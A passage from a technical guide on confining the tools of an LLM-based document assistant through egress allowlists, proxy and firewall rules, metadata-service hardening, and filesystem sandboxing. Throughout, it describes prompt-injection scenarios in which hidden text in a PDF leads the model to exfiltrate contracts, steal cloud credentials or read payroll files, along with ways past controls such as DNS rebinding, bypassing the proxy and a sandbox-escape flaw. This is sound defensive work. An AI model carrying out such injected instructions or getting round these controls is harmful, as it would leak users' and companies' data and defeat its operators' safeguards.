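In Codex, the entry `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, while GitHub's *Network Permissions* says that it covers both. A team that copies its list from Codex to GitHub's firewall would therefore permit more hosts than before, and no failed request would alert the team. In Claude Code's list, an entry without a port permits every port on that host. In Codex, Claude Code and GitHub's firewall, a rule that blocks a host overrides one that permits it.

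Outsiders may control some subdomains of an allowed domain. AWS's sample policy permits `.amazonaws.com`, which the guide warns includes public storage and other services that any AWS customer can set up. The guide recommends using private connections to the AWS services that the agent uses and allowing only specific outside domains.

A short policy for the document assistant could look like this, in a made-up notation where `*.` covers subdomains only:

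```
block   internal.acme.example
allow   api.model-provider.example:443   # the language model
allow   www.legislation.gov.uk:443       # statutes
allow   *.acme.example:443               # the company's public sites
deny    everything else
```

It is easy to leave the language model's own address off the allowlist. Docker warns that one of its sample sandbox policies, which permits only software download sites, would cut a coding agent off from its model.

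Four requests show how the policy works, assuming a proxy outside a network namespace that has no other route:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_url` opens a statute on `www.legislation.gov.uk` | Tunnel opens | An allow rule matches |
| A hidden sentence in a PDF makes `fetch_url` contact `collector.example` | 403 | No allow rule matches |
| `fetch_url` opens `internal.acme.example` | 403 | The block rule comes before the wildcard |
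| `run_python` ignores the proxy and connects straight to an outside address | Connection fails | The namespace has no route |

The last request is the most important test. If the developers had set only the proxy variables, the first three results would be the same, but `run_python` would reach the outside address. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* suggests similar tests with one permitted site and one unlisted site. It says to expect a timeout for the unlisted site, but GitHub's architecture page shows a 403, so a test script should accept either and check the log.

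The policy would also break `crm_lookup`. A database connection doesn't normally use HTTP, so the driver wouldn't use the proxy and would have no route to the database. GitHub's firewall also drops non-HTTP traffic without checking its destination. The developers could add a network rule for that one database address and port, or move the lookup into a separate service that the assistant calls over HTTP.

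Because all four tools run in one process, the proxy can't distinguish their requests. `run_python` doesn't need internet access to calculate totals and draw charts, but it gets the same access as `fetch_url` until the developers run it separately. They can install any extra Python packages it needs in advance. Codex's cloud version takes this approach, with internet access during setup and, by default, none once the agent starts work.

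Coding agents usually need much longer allowlists. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has a preset of about 70 domains for downloading software, including `google.com` and `github.com`. A document assistant should need only a few domains, so copying a coding agent's preset would give it a lot of access it doesn't need.

Some proxies ask for approval before refusing an unlisted host. When a command in Claude Code contacts a new host, the proxy can hold the connection while the user decides. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, a classifier reviews the command and its hosts, and approval lasts for that command alone. Approving hosts as needed keeps the permanent list short, but it reintroduces a judgement that an attacker may be able to influence. A strict setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking, which suits a server better.

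### Tools that must read the open web

An allowlist works poorly for a research tool. If employees want the assistant to look into any supplier, developers can't list the sites in advance. Permitting every site would let a hijacked model send data to any of them. There are three partial solutions, which developers can combine.

**A separate fetching service** takes an address and returns the page's text. Only this service can reach the open web, and the assistant can reach only the service, so `run_python` has no direct internet access. The service holds no customer records or passwords that a malicious page could expose. But the assistant still chooses the address, so a hijacked model could put part of a contract into a web address on an attacker's site, and the service would send it there. The developers can reduce this risk by having the service open only links that the employee typed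 or that a search returned. This limits research, because the assistant can't freely follow links from one page to another.

AWS sells a managed search tool that could fill part of this role. *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) describes two levels of domain filter. The agent can pass a list of domains to include or exclude with each search, and an administrator can set an allowlist for the whole gateway, with up to 100 domains per list. Only the administrator's list is a security control, since a hijacked model can change the list it passes. The 100-domain limit makes the allowlist better suited to a set of trusted publications than to the whole web.

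**A cached index** answers searches from copies of pages that its operator collected earlier. Codex uses one by default for web search, maintained by OpenAI. Since the search doesn't fetch the live page, an attacker's website receives no request and therefore no data. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* says that search queries stay within AWS. The operator still receives the queries, so the company has to trust it with whatever the model includes in them. An index may also be out of date or lack the page the employee wants. It protects better against data leaks than against prompt injection, because a stored page can contain malicious instructions. OpenAI says a cache reduces exposure to injected text but advises developers to treat the results as untrusted.

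Limiting a tool to **read-only methods** blocks requests meant to send or change information. Codex's cloud version, for example, can allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information, and block methods such as POST. Enforcing this on an HTTPS site requires a component that can decrypt the traffic, which has its own drawbacks. The rule also stops only some leaks. It would block the attack OpenAI describes, which sends data in a POST request, but not GitHub's example, which puts the secret in the address of a GET request. A read-only rule is a weak substitute for a fetching service but a useful addition to one, because it prevents a model from submitting forms or uploading whole files.

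A cached index is the best starting point for the document assistant because it lets employees look up a company without sending a request to that company's site. If they often need newer pages, the developers can add a service that fetches only links an employee typed. In either case, `run_python` should have no internet access.

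## How are internal addresses and metadata services blocked at the network layer?

A hostname on the allowlist can still lead to an internal machine, because whoever runs a domain's DNS decides which address it resolves to. A tool that reads the open web has no short allowlist. In both cases, developers can add rules that block connections to internal IP addresses. These rules are practical because nearly all internal addresses fall into a few well-known ranges.

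### The ranges to refuse

The number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address stay fixed. `10.0.0.0/8` therefore covers every address starting with `10.`, and `/32` covers a single IPv4 address.

| Kind | IPv4 | IPv6 | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | `127.0.0.0/8` | `::1/128` | Services on the same machine, which often trust any local caller |
| Private (IPv4), unique local (IPv6) | `192.168.0.0/16`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `10.0.0.0/8` | `fc00::/7` | Databases, dashboards and internal APIs; AWS's IPv6 metadata address |
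| Link-local | `169.254.0.0/16` | `fe80::/10` | The IPv4 metadata services of most large clouds; devices on the same segment |
| Carrier-grade NAT | `100.64.0.0/10` | none | Customers who share an internet provider's public address; internal machines on some clouds and VPNs |
| Multicast | `224.0.0.0/4` | `ff00::/8` | Groups of devices that listen for announcements |
| "This network" (IPv4), unspecified (IPv6) | `0.0.0.0/8` | `::/128` | On Linux, `0.0.0.0` usually leads back to the same machine |
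| IPv4-mapped | none | `::ffff:0:0/96` | Any IPv4 address, written in IPv6 form |

Routers may forward traffic to private addresses but not to link-local ones, according to IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), the official register of reserved ranges. A private address can therefore lead to a machine anywhere on the company network. The register is a good starting point for a blocking policy, but it omits multicast addresses, which Netify's *Special Networks* includes.

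AWS's metadata service has a link-local IPv4 address, `169.254.169.254`, but its IPv6 address, `fd00:ec2::254`, is in the unique local range. Blocking only link-local addresses in both protocols would therefore miss the IPv6 address. That address is off unless the customer enables it, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*.

Blocking the whole link-local range is safer than blocking only the well-known metadata address, because Amazon's container service hands out credentials at another address in that range, `169.254.170.2`. The full table still needs separate entries for `168.63.129.16`, which Azure uses for some of its platform services and which is outside all these ranges, and for any internal services a company has on public addresses.

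### A rule on the host

Suppose the document assistant runs directly on a Linux server under an account named `assistant`, with no proxy yet. An administrator could use iptables, a standard Linux firewall tool:

```
# replies, so that staff on the internal network can use the assistant
iptables -A OUTPUT -m conntrack --ctstate ESTABLISHED,RELATED -j ACCEPT
# the DNS resolver and the customer database
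iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner assistant -p udp -d 10.0.0.2 --dport 53 -j ACCEPT
iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner assistant -p tcp -d 10.20.0.15 --dport 5432 -j ACCEPT
# then one line like these for each range in the table
iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner assistant -d 10.0.0.0/8 -j REJECT
iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner assistant -d 169.254.0.0/16 -j REJECT
ip6tables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner assistant -d fc00::/7 -j REJECT
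```

The firewall applies the first line that matches a packet, so the exceptions come first. Without the line that allows replies, the firewall would block the server's responses to employees whose computers have private addresses. IPv6 has a separate tool and needs its own exceptions.

These rules work only if the assistant has its own account and can't become an administrator. They also disappear at the next restart unless someone makes them persistent, according to AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service*. AWS gives a similar rule for a web server's account and another that refuses every account except one. It suggests the second may be easier to manage because newly installed software doesn't gain access by accident.

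Traffic from a container with its own network namespace normally passes through the host's FORWARD chain, so rules in the OUTPUT chain don't apply to it. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a production system whose FORWARD rules let each agent connect only to the proxy's address and port. A container can also reach services on the host through its gateway address. That traffic goes through the INPUT chain, so the system has a separate rule there. The system also disables IPv6 on the agents' network.

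Host rules can also fail without an error message. In tests on Ubuntu 24.04 for InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a systemd user service configured to have no network access could still reach everything. A firewall rule was meant to accept traffic from every account except the agent's, but it refused the last packets of other users' connections.

### The same rule in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines, called nodes. It puts containers into pods, and those in one pod share a network address. A NetworkPolicy lists the connections that a set of pods may make:

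```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: assistant-egress
  namespace: assistant
spec:
  podSelector: {}              # every pod in this namespace
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:                        # DNS
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
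  - to:                        # the public web
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except: [0.0.0.0/8, 10.0.0.0/8, 100.64.0.0/10, 127.0.0.0/8,
                 169.254.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, 224.0.0.0/4]
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

This policy extends one from *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (dylanmtaylor, 2025), which excluded only the metadata address and so left internal web pages reachable. It blocks all IPv6 addresses because no rule allows them.

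The cluster needs a network plugin that enforces these policies. Without one, Kubernetes accepts a policy but it has no effect, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. Even with a plugin, a pod can always contact its own node and loopback address, and most plugins don't apply policies to pods that use the node's network directly.

The `except` list only narrows the permission it belongs to, though it is easy to misread as a ban. Kubernetes adds up the permissions from every policy that applies to a pod, so a second policy permitting `0.0.0.0/0` would open the metadata address again. Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, has a ClusterNetworkPolicy with a Deny action that takes effect before any team's own policy.

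AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* lists further limits on EKS. AWS's plugin ignores IPv6 rules on an IPv4 cluster and IPv4 rules on an IPv6 cluster, and it filters only a pod's main network interface. It also can't apply policies to standalone pods, which no Deployment or similar controller owns. A developer who starts a new standalone pod for each `run_python` call could easily overlook this limit.

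### Checking the address in use

Firewalls and network policies act on packets, so they always test the real destination. A check inside an application or proxy usually starts from a URL, which may contain a hostname, an unusual spelling of an IP address, or an IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 one. Comparing the URL's text with a list of forbidden strings will miss some of these, so the check has to use the resolved address, and the connection has to go to that same address.

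DNS rebinding exploits a gap between the two. The attacker needs a domain and control of the DNS server that answers for it.

1. A hidden sentence in a document makes the assistant fetch a page on the attacker's domain.
2. The filter looks up the name, receives a public address and approves the request.
3. The HTTP library looks up the name again in order to connect. The attacker's DNS server now answers with an internal address.
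4. The library connects to the internal machine, although the filter approved a different one.

LangChain had this flaw in a function that downloads images to estimate how many tokens they will use. At first the function had no SSRF protection, according to Corgea's *LangChain affected by SSRF via image_url token counting in ChatOpenAI.get_num_tokens_from_messages*. Version 1.1.9 of the `langchain-openai` package added a URL check, but the download then did its own DNS lookup. GitHub's *langchain-openai* (2026) rates the remaining flaw as low severity because the function only measured the image and never returned the response. An attacker could at most infer which internal ports were open. The same flaw in `fetch_url` would be much worse, since that tool passes the page's text to the model.

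Version 1.1.14 closed the gap with the standard remedy, known as address pinning:

```
addresses = resolve(hostname)              # one lookup
if none were returned, or any is not public: refuse
connect to one of those addresses          # no second lookup
    (still use the hostname to verify the certificate)
on a redirect: start again with the new URL
```

Every address a DNS lookup returns needs testing, because a client may try the second if the first doesn't respond. The egress proxy in Permit.io's *Security* refuses the whole connection if any address is internal. Redirects need the same check, which LangChain's web crawler lacked. The fix in `langchain-openai` stops following redirects. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an Internet-Draft by Syed (2026), permits them if the server repeats the check. It cites public reports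 of both problems in MCP servers that fetch web pages, and recommends also restricting egress at the operating-system or container level.

Codex blocks names that resolve to non-public addresses and names whose lookup fails, but it doesn't pin addresses. OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" and says it reduces the risk of DNS rebinding without eliminating it. Where hostile DNS is a concern, OpenAI advises enforcing egress controls at a lower layer as well. A firewall rule on the address ranges does this, because it checks each packet's destination address after DNS lookup is complete.

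The risk from DNS rebinding depends on the hostname rules. With a short allowlist, an attacker would first have to control DNS for a permitted name, so rebinding is a fairly remote threat to the assistant's statute lookups. It is a serious threat to a service that fetches arbitrary pages. Permitting only HTTPS helps protect such a service because an internal server normally can't present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, although the attempt may still reveal that a port is open.

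### The proxy's own traffic

If the address rules cover only the assistant, it can bypass them through an egress proxy. When `fetch_url` requests a page through the proxy, the assistant's firewall permits the packets because they are addressed to the proxy. The real destination is in the contents of the request, which the firewall doesn't inspect. The proxy then opens its own connection to that destination, and the assistant's rules don't apply to it.

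The range rules therefore have to apply to the proxy's outgoing traffic. In Kubernetes, the policy above would apply to the proxy's pods instead, and the assistant's own policy would permit only the proxy and the database. The proxy software should also check addresses itself. *Smokescreen*, an open-source proxy that the payments company Stripe built for its outgoing traffic, resolves each name and refuses any that leads to an internal address. Stripe's webhooks send notifications to addresses that customers choose, and Smokescreen was built partly to stop outsiders from using them to scan Stripe's internal network. The proxy that simedw describes also pins the address.

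Other proxies need more configuration. Squid's default rules refuse loopback and link-local destinations but have no such rule for private ones, so a broad allow rule added later could expose the internal network. Squid also stops at the first rule that matches, and an earlier default rule permits all requests from Squid's own machine. If the assistant shared that machine and connected through loopback, its requests would never be checked against the link-local rule. Comments in the Squid manual warn that the loopback and link-local refusals may become "critically important" once an administrator starts allowing external requests.

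A link-local address refers to something local to the machine making the connection. If the proxy runs on its own server, a forged request sent through it reaches that server's metadata service and returns the proxy's credentials. If the proxy's role has broad permissions, the attacker gains them even when the assistant's role is tightly restricted.

### What the metadata service can refuse by itself

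The original version of AWS's metadata service, IMDSv1, answers any simple GET request, which is what `fetch_url` sends. With IMDSv2, a program must first send a PUT request to obtain a session token, then include the token in a header of each later request. A token lasts six hours at most.

Many SSRF flaws let an attacker choose the URL but not send a PUT request or add a header. IMDSv2 requires both, and AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that this combination stops the vast majority of the real SSRF flaws the company analysed. Requiring only a fixed header would be weaker, because AWS found many flaws that let attackers set headers. IMDSv2 also refuses a token to any request with an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which proxies commonly add. Squid can't add that header inside an encrypted tunnel, so the proxy still needs its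 address rules.

Tokens don't stop `run_python`. Code on the server can send the PUT request like any legitimate program.

The hop limit restricts how far the reply containing the token can travel. Each machine that forwards a packet subtracts one from the packet's counter and drops the packet when the counter reaches zero. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches a program on the server itself but not one in a container behind a virtual network, which is one hop further. AWS's *IMDSv2* says that Amazon Linux 2023 requires tokens but sets the limit to 2 so that containers can use the service. Someone running untrusted code in containers should lower it.

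Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that requiring IMDSv2 isn't enough for this reason, and recommends a hop limit of 1 with a NetworkPolicy as a second layer. wcarlsen (2026) obtained a node's credentials from inside a pod. Nodes commonly have permission to download container images and read stored configuration values, which some teams keep alongside secrets. wcarlsen also recommends a hop limit of 1, which may affect some Kubernetes add-ons.

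The hop limit applies only to the token reply, so it helps little unless the server also rejects IMDSv1 requests. An account-wide default doesn't change existing servers, and a launch template can override it, but AWS has an enforcement setting that makes any launch permitting IMDSv1 fail.

Switching off the metadata service is the most thorough option, and the best one when nothing on the server uses it. On EKS, pods that get their own role through AWS's newer mechanisms don't need it. If something else on the server does, the server's role should have as few permissions as possible. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* gives the same advice for Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean, where pods can also reach the metadata service by default.

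### A tool that needs one internal service

`crm_lookup` has to reach the customer database, which has a private address. The host rules above already permit that one address and port, and the Kubernetes equivalent is another entry under `egress`:

```yaml
  - to:                        # the customer database
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 10.20.0.15/32
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 5432}
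```

Permitting all of `10.0.0.0/8` would also work, but it would open every dashboard and admin page in that range. For exceptions, Codex accepts only an exact IP address or `localhost`, not a wildcard. A hostname that resolves to a private address stays blocked even if it is on the allowlist. Zulip, an open-source chat server that uses Smokescreen, shows a similar exception for a webhook at `10.17.17.17`. The webhook uses port 80, but the setting that permits it lists only the address, so a firewall rule could narrow the exception to that port.

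Rules that name exact addresses need maintenance because some managed databases change address when a standby takes over, and the lookup then fails until someone updates the rule. Allowing a small subnet that contains only databases is a reasonable compromise. For a database inside the cluster, Kubernetes recommends selecting pods by label, because their addresses change often.

Like the proxy's allowlist, the exception also covers `run_python` until the developers run it separately.

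### One request through every layer

Suppose a supplier's PDF contains a hidden instruction to read the metadata service. The assistant runs directly on its server, and the proxy runs on a different one. The model could try `fetch_url`, which uses the proxy, or `run_python`, which doesn't have to.

| Layer | `fetch_url` through the proxy | `run_python` directly |
|---|---|---|
| In-library filter | Refuses, unless rebinding or a bug gets past it | Never runs |
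| Assistant's firewall | Permits, because the packets go to the proxy | Refuses |
| Proxy's hostname rules | Refuse, unless a permitted name resolves to the address | Not involved |
| Proxy's address check | Refuses after the lookup | Not involved |
| Proxy's firewall | Refuses, even if the check above is missing | Not involved |
| Session tokens | Stop a plain GET request | Don't help, since the code can request one |
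| Hop limit of 1 | No effect, since the proxy runs directly on its server | No effect, since the code runs directly on the server |
| Role with few rights | Limits what the proxy's credentials can do | Limits what the assistant's credentials can do |

For `run_python`, the firewall is the only layer here that prevents the theft, so a mistake in one rule would expose the assistant's credentials. If the assistant doesn't need the metadata service, switching it off removes this dependence on the firewall. Moving the code into a container would make the hop limit effective, provided the container doesn't share the host's network.

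## How can a tool read the files it needs without reaching the rest?

Suppose a hidden sentence in a PDF makes the model call `read_file` with the path `../payroll/salaries.csv`, which leads from `/data/uploads` into `/data/payroll`. If the assistant's account can read that file, `read_file` returns the salaries.

Giving the assistant its own account, without access to the payroll folder, would stop this request. But every account can read many of the files on a typical server, and `read_file` and `run_python` have the same file permissions if they run under the same account. Operating systems have several stricter mechanisms, which produce different results for this request.

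| Mechanism | Result of the request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whole disk mounted read-only | Salaries returned | The mount refuses only changes |
| chroot to `/data/uploads` | File not found | `..` can't climb above the new root |
| Mount namespace containing only the uploads | File not found | The payroll folder isn't in the process's view |
| Landlock, with reading allowed only in the uploads | Permission denied | No rule covers the payroll folder |
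| Seatbelt (macOS), restricting writes only | Salaries returned | The profile allows reading by default |
| Seatbelt, refusing by default | Not permitted | The profile doesn't list the folder |
| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Error | The path leaves the uploads folder |

### chroot

`chroot` is an old Unix system call that changes which directory a process treats as `/`, the top of the filesystem. Background services used to call it on themselves before opening paths supplied by strangers, and opening such paths is very close to what `read_file` does.

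The chroot system call was never a full security boundary. Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)* says it changes only one part of how Linux interprets paths and isn't intended for any security purpose. The process keeps any files and folders it already had open, as well as its current working directory, which may be outside the new root. If someone later moves a folder out of the new root while the process is working in it, the process can reach the rest of the disk from there. A process with administrator rights can get out without anyone moving a folder.

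A careful program can avoid most of these gaps by changing directory, closing open files and giving up its administrator rights, but a mount namespace provides the same isolation with fewer chances for mistakes.

### A mount namespace with a new root

A mount attaches a set of files at some point in the directory tree. A process in a mount namespace has its own set of mounts, so an administrator can give it a directory tree that doesn't contain `/data/payroll`.

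bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that builds such trees, and both Claude Code and Codex use it. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts from a completely empty root held in memory, which disappears when the last process in the sandbox exits. The administrator then adds what the program needs:

- `--ro-bind` makes a folder from the host appear in the sandbox, read-only.
- `--bind` does the same but allows writing.
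- `--tmpfs` creates an empty temporary folder in memory.

The first two are bind mounts, which make an existing folder available at a second location without copying it. A change made through a writable bind mount therefore changes the original.

The order of the options matters. To protect a settings folder inside a writable folder, the administrator must add the writable mount first and the read-only mount second, because a writable mount added later would cover the read-only one. The `--remount-ro` option makes a single mount read-only and does not change any mounts beneath it.

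Linux publishes information about running processes in `/proc`, including their environment variables, so sharing the host's `/proc` with a tool could expose another process's passwords. bubblewrap can give the sandbox its own process list and a fresh `/proc` that shows only the sandbox's processes.

bubblewrap usually relies on user namespaces, which let an ordinary account hold administrator powers inside a limited environment. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block this by default, and Anthropic's remedy is a security profile that permits it for bubblewrap alone. An unprivileged container causes a different problem, because bubblewrap can't mount a fresh `/proc` there. Claude Code has a setting that reuses the container's existing `/proc`, but it reveals more about other processes. A simpler option on a server is often to start a separate container for the tool and mount only the necessary folders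 into it, since containers get their view of the disk from the same Linux feature.

### Landlock and Seatbelt

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, leaves the directory tree as it is and restricts what a process can do in it. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that any process can apply the restrictions to itself without administrator rights. In a simplified notation, a policy for `read_file` might look like this:

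```
control   read, list, execute, write, truncate, create, delete
allow     read, list             /data/uploads
allow     read, list, execute    /usr
apply to this process            # permanent, and inherited by its children
```

The first line lists the actions that Landlock blocks unless a later rule allows them. With one minor exception, an action missing from that line stays unrestricted, so a policy that omits "write" there doesn't limit writing.

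Landlock has no rule for denying part of an allowed folder. Allowing `/data` would also allow the payroll folder inside it, so the policy has to name `/data/uploads` instead. Partly for this reason, Salaün recommends granting rights to the smallest practical folders.

Landlock doesn't stop a restricted process from looking up a file's size and dates, changing the permissions of files it owns, or using files it already had open. On older kernels, it also couldn't stop a program from emptying a file, and it restricted only the thread that requested it and any threads that thread later started. A Python web server may already have other threads running, and these would remain unrestricted. Applying the policy at startup, before the server opens files or starts more threads, avoids leaving files open or threads unrestricted.

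Salaün's sample code continues without protection if the kernel doesn't support Landlock. That is sensible for desktop software, whose developer can't choose the user's kernel. Developers who run the assistant on a server can choose the kernel, so the assistant should refuse to start if Landlock is unavailable. Codex is stricter than the sample code and refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

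Salaün argues that namespaces weren't designed for access control and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially if untrusted programs can manipulate them. bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option partly addresses this by stopping the program from creating new user namespaces and rearranging its mounts. A mount namespace is still the better main control for the document assistant, because actions that Landlock doesn't cover can't leak a file that isn't in the view. Landlock is a good second layer and can also serve as a fallback on servers that block namespaces, as it does in Codex.

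On macOS, coding agents use Seatbelt, which applies a written profile to a process. jmmv.dev (2019) shows a profile from the build tool Bazel that allows everything except writes outside a few listed folders. A program under that profile could read the salaries but not change them. Trail of Bits recommends blocking everything by default, then listing the folders whose contents the program may read. Its sample profile still lets the program see the names and sizes of files elsewhere.

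The manual page *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* marks the command that applies these profiles as deprecated, although Codex still uses it. Developers who build the assistant on a Mac and run it on Linux should test the file restrictions on Linux, because Seatbelt rules don't apply there.

### Keeping one path below a folder with openat2

The mechanisms above restrict a whole process. `openat2`, a Linux system call for opening files, restricts one lookup at a time. The application opens `/data/uploads` once, then passes Linux that open folder together with the untrusted path and one or more flags. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* lists these, among others:

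| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Fails if any step of the path leaves the folder, and rejects paths starting with `/` |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the folder as `/` for this lookup, so `..` can't climb above it |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Fails if any part of the path is a symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Refuses special links in `/proc`, some of which can lead out of a container |
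| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Fails if the path crosses into another mount |

Linux checks the path while opening the file, so an attacker can't swap the file between the check and its use. This is the filesystem equivalent of address pinning. If another program moves folders during the lookup and Linux can't confirm that the path stays inside the allowed folder, the call fails and the application can try again.

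Checks like this are hard to write correctly, even inside an operating system. FreeBSD had a similar flag, but a bug made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement.

`openat2` has been available since Linux 5.6, but the standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it, so Python developers need a small wrapper. It is also only an in-library filter, though a very good one, so code in `run_python` can bypass it by opening files in the ordinary way.

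### Read-only doesn't mean secret

A read-only mount stops a program from altering files, but the program can still read them and put their contents into a web address, a results file or the model's answer. Developers therefore need one list of what a tool may change and another of what it may read, and the second should usually cover much less than the whole filesystem.

Coding agents are a poor model here, because the best-known ones restrict writing much more tightly than reading. Their documentation in mid to late 2026 gave these defaults:

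| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Commands can read | The whole computer, apart from certain denied folders | Files across the user's computer |
| Commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder for each user, and folders the user adds | The current workspace, which includes `/tmp` |
| How to limit reading | Deny individual paths, or block home folders and mounted drives with one setting | Choose a custom permission profile |

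Anthropic warns that Claude Code lets commands read credential files by default, and provides no built-in list of such files to block. If the sandbox had been on with its defaults during Anthropic's phishing exercise, the agent could still have read the cloud credentials, and only the network rules could have kept them from reaching the attacker. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* describes the same split in Codex and presents it as a balance between convenience and security.

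Broad read access is convenient for a coding agent because compilers and package managers keep libraries and settings all over the disk. A server tool with one known job needs less access. `read_file`, for example, needs only one employee's documents and the program files that run it.

Developers can keep a secret from a tool by leaving it out of the files the tool can see, or by including the surrounding folder and denying access to that one file. A deny list protects only the secrets that developers remember to cover. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a Codex rule that denies access to every file ending in `.env`, a common place for passwords. On Linux, Codex finds the matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user can limit how many folders deep it searches. A password file below that depth, or one created after the sandbox starts, presumably stays readable.

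A profile on the same page reverses the default by denying access to the whole disk, then restoring read access to a minimal set of system folders and write access to the workspace. This is the right pattern for a server too.

### Symbolic links

Anthropic's warning about symbolic links in Cowork also applies to uploaded archives. Suppose an employee uploads a ZIP file and the assistant unpacks it into `/data/uploads/zip17`. If the archive contains a symbolic link called `report.pdf` that points to the payroll file, a filter that checks only the path's text will accept the link because its path begins with `/data/uploads`.

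A symbolic link in a directory that `read_file` is allowed to read can point to a payroll file elsewhere. The tool can catch this by resolving the link and checking the resulting path before opening the file, but someone could change the link after the check. `openat2` prevents this because it can restrict where the path leads while opening the file. Running `read_file` in its own mount namespace that leaves out the payroll file also keeps the link from reaching it.

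Links also complicate deny rules, because a denied file may have a second name. On macOS, if a denied path passes through a link, Claude Code's sandbox denies the real location too.

A symbolic link can resolve differently inside and outside a sandbox. Code in `run_python` might create a link called `chart.png` that points to `/etc/app/settings`. That path doesn't exist inside the sandbox, but the main application can see the server's full filesystem, so when it collects the results, the link leads to the real settings file. The application should therefore open results with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, and accept only regular files.

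### Settings inside a writable folder

If a tool can write to a file that another program later runs or reads as settings, it can get around its own restrictions, because the other program may have no sandbox. Anthropic gives shell startup files and folders of executable programs as examples, and notes that an agent without filesystem isolation could use them to gain network access.

Such files are harder to protect when they don't exist yet. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) reports that in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.2, malicious code in the Linux sandbox could create a missing settings file. Commands in that file would then run with the user's full access the next time Claude Code started.

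The fault occurred because a read-only mount can only cover a file that exists, and the folder around the missing file was writable. Claude Code now puts an empty read-only placeholder at each missing path while a command runs, then removes it. If something kills the session before the removal, the placeholders remain and can stop the user from saving settings.

Claude Code also protects its own folders for skills and hooks, editor settings, and parts of Git repositories, and a rule allowing writes elsewhere can't override this protection. Codex makes `.git` read-only, along with `.agents` and `.codex` if those folders exist. It is less clear what happens if either of those two folders is missing, so a cautious user could create both in advance.

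Server developers can avoid most of this by keeping settings and code out of any folder a tool can write to. They should also never start the application from one. When Python runs a script, it normally looks for modules in the script's folder first, so a file left there by `run_python` could replace one of the application's libraries.

### Temporary and shared folders

Temporary folders are easy to forget because nearly every program expects to write to one. If every `run_python` job shares `/tmp`, one employee's job may be able to read text extracted from another employee's contract. A hijacked job can also leave a file there for a later job to read or run.

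Claude Code gives each user a separate temporary folder, but two sessions of the same user may share it. In Codex, a custom profile can deny both `/tmp` and the folder named in `TMPDIR`, the variable that tells programs where to put temporary files. For a server, a new empty `/tmp` for each job is safer and needs only one bubblewrap option.

The same problem affects any folder that outlasts a session. Anthropic warns that each time an agent starts, it reloads any text injected into a mounted workspace, a memory file or a scheduled agent's stored state. If the document assistant saved a summary of each contract, a hidden instruction could survive in a summary after someone deleted the original PDF. The developers should keep each employee's summaries separate, delete them with their source, and treat them as untrusted text.

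### Mount modes and throwaway workspaces

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and nothing else from the computer. Anthropic offers three modes for mounted folders:

- **Read-only** suits reference material, such as signed contracts.
- **Read-write** suits a folder where the agent edits files and tidies up after itself.
- **Read-write without deletion** suits a folder where the agent should add or edit files but a lost file would be costly.

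In business accounts, administrators can also limit which folders users may mount.

Removing only the right to delete gives partial protection, because a program that can overwrite a file may still be able to destroy its contents. Ordinary Linux mounts can't block deletion while allowing writes. Landlock can come close, since it has separate rights for writing, truncating, creating and deleting. But renaming a file also requires the deletion right, so software that saves by writing a temporary file and renaming it would fail. For important documents, it is safer to keep the originals read-only and save edited copies in a separate folder.

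A copy-on-write workspace lets a program appear to edit files without changing the originals. With bubblewrap's `--tmp-overlay` option, the program reads the real files, but anything it writes goes into memory and is lost when the sandbox exits. The `--overlay` option instead keeps the changes in a separate folder, where the application can inspect them before accepting any.

Neither option hides files, so the underlying folder must contain only files the program may read. If an overlay is combined with Landlock, the Landlock rules should cover the merged folder, because rules on the folders beneath it don't apply there. An overlay is most useful for large folders. For a handful of contracts, copying them into a new folder for each job is simpler.

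### A mount plan for the document assistant

The four tools need different files, so the plan starts by moving each of them into its own process.

| Process | Can read | Can also write | Not in its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main application | Its code and settings | `/data/uploads` and the job folders | Payroll and other applications |
| `read_file` | The current employee's documents | Nothing | Settings, keys and other employees' documents |
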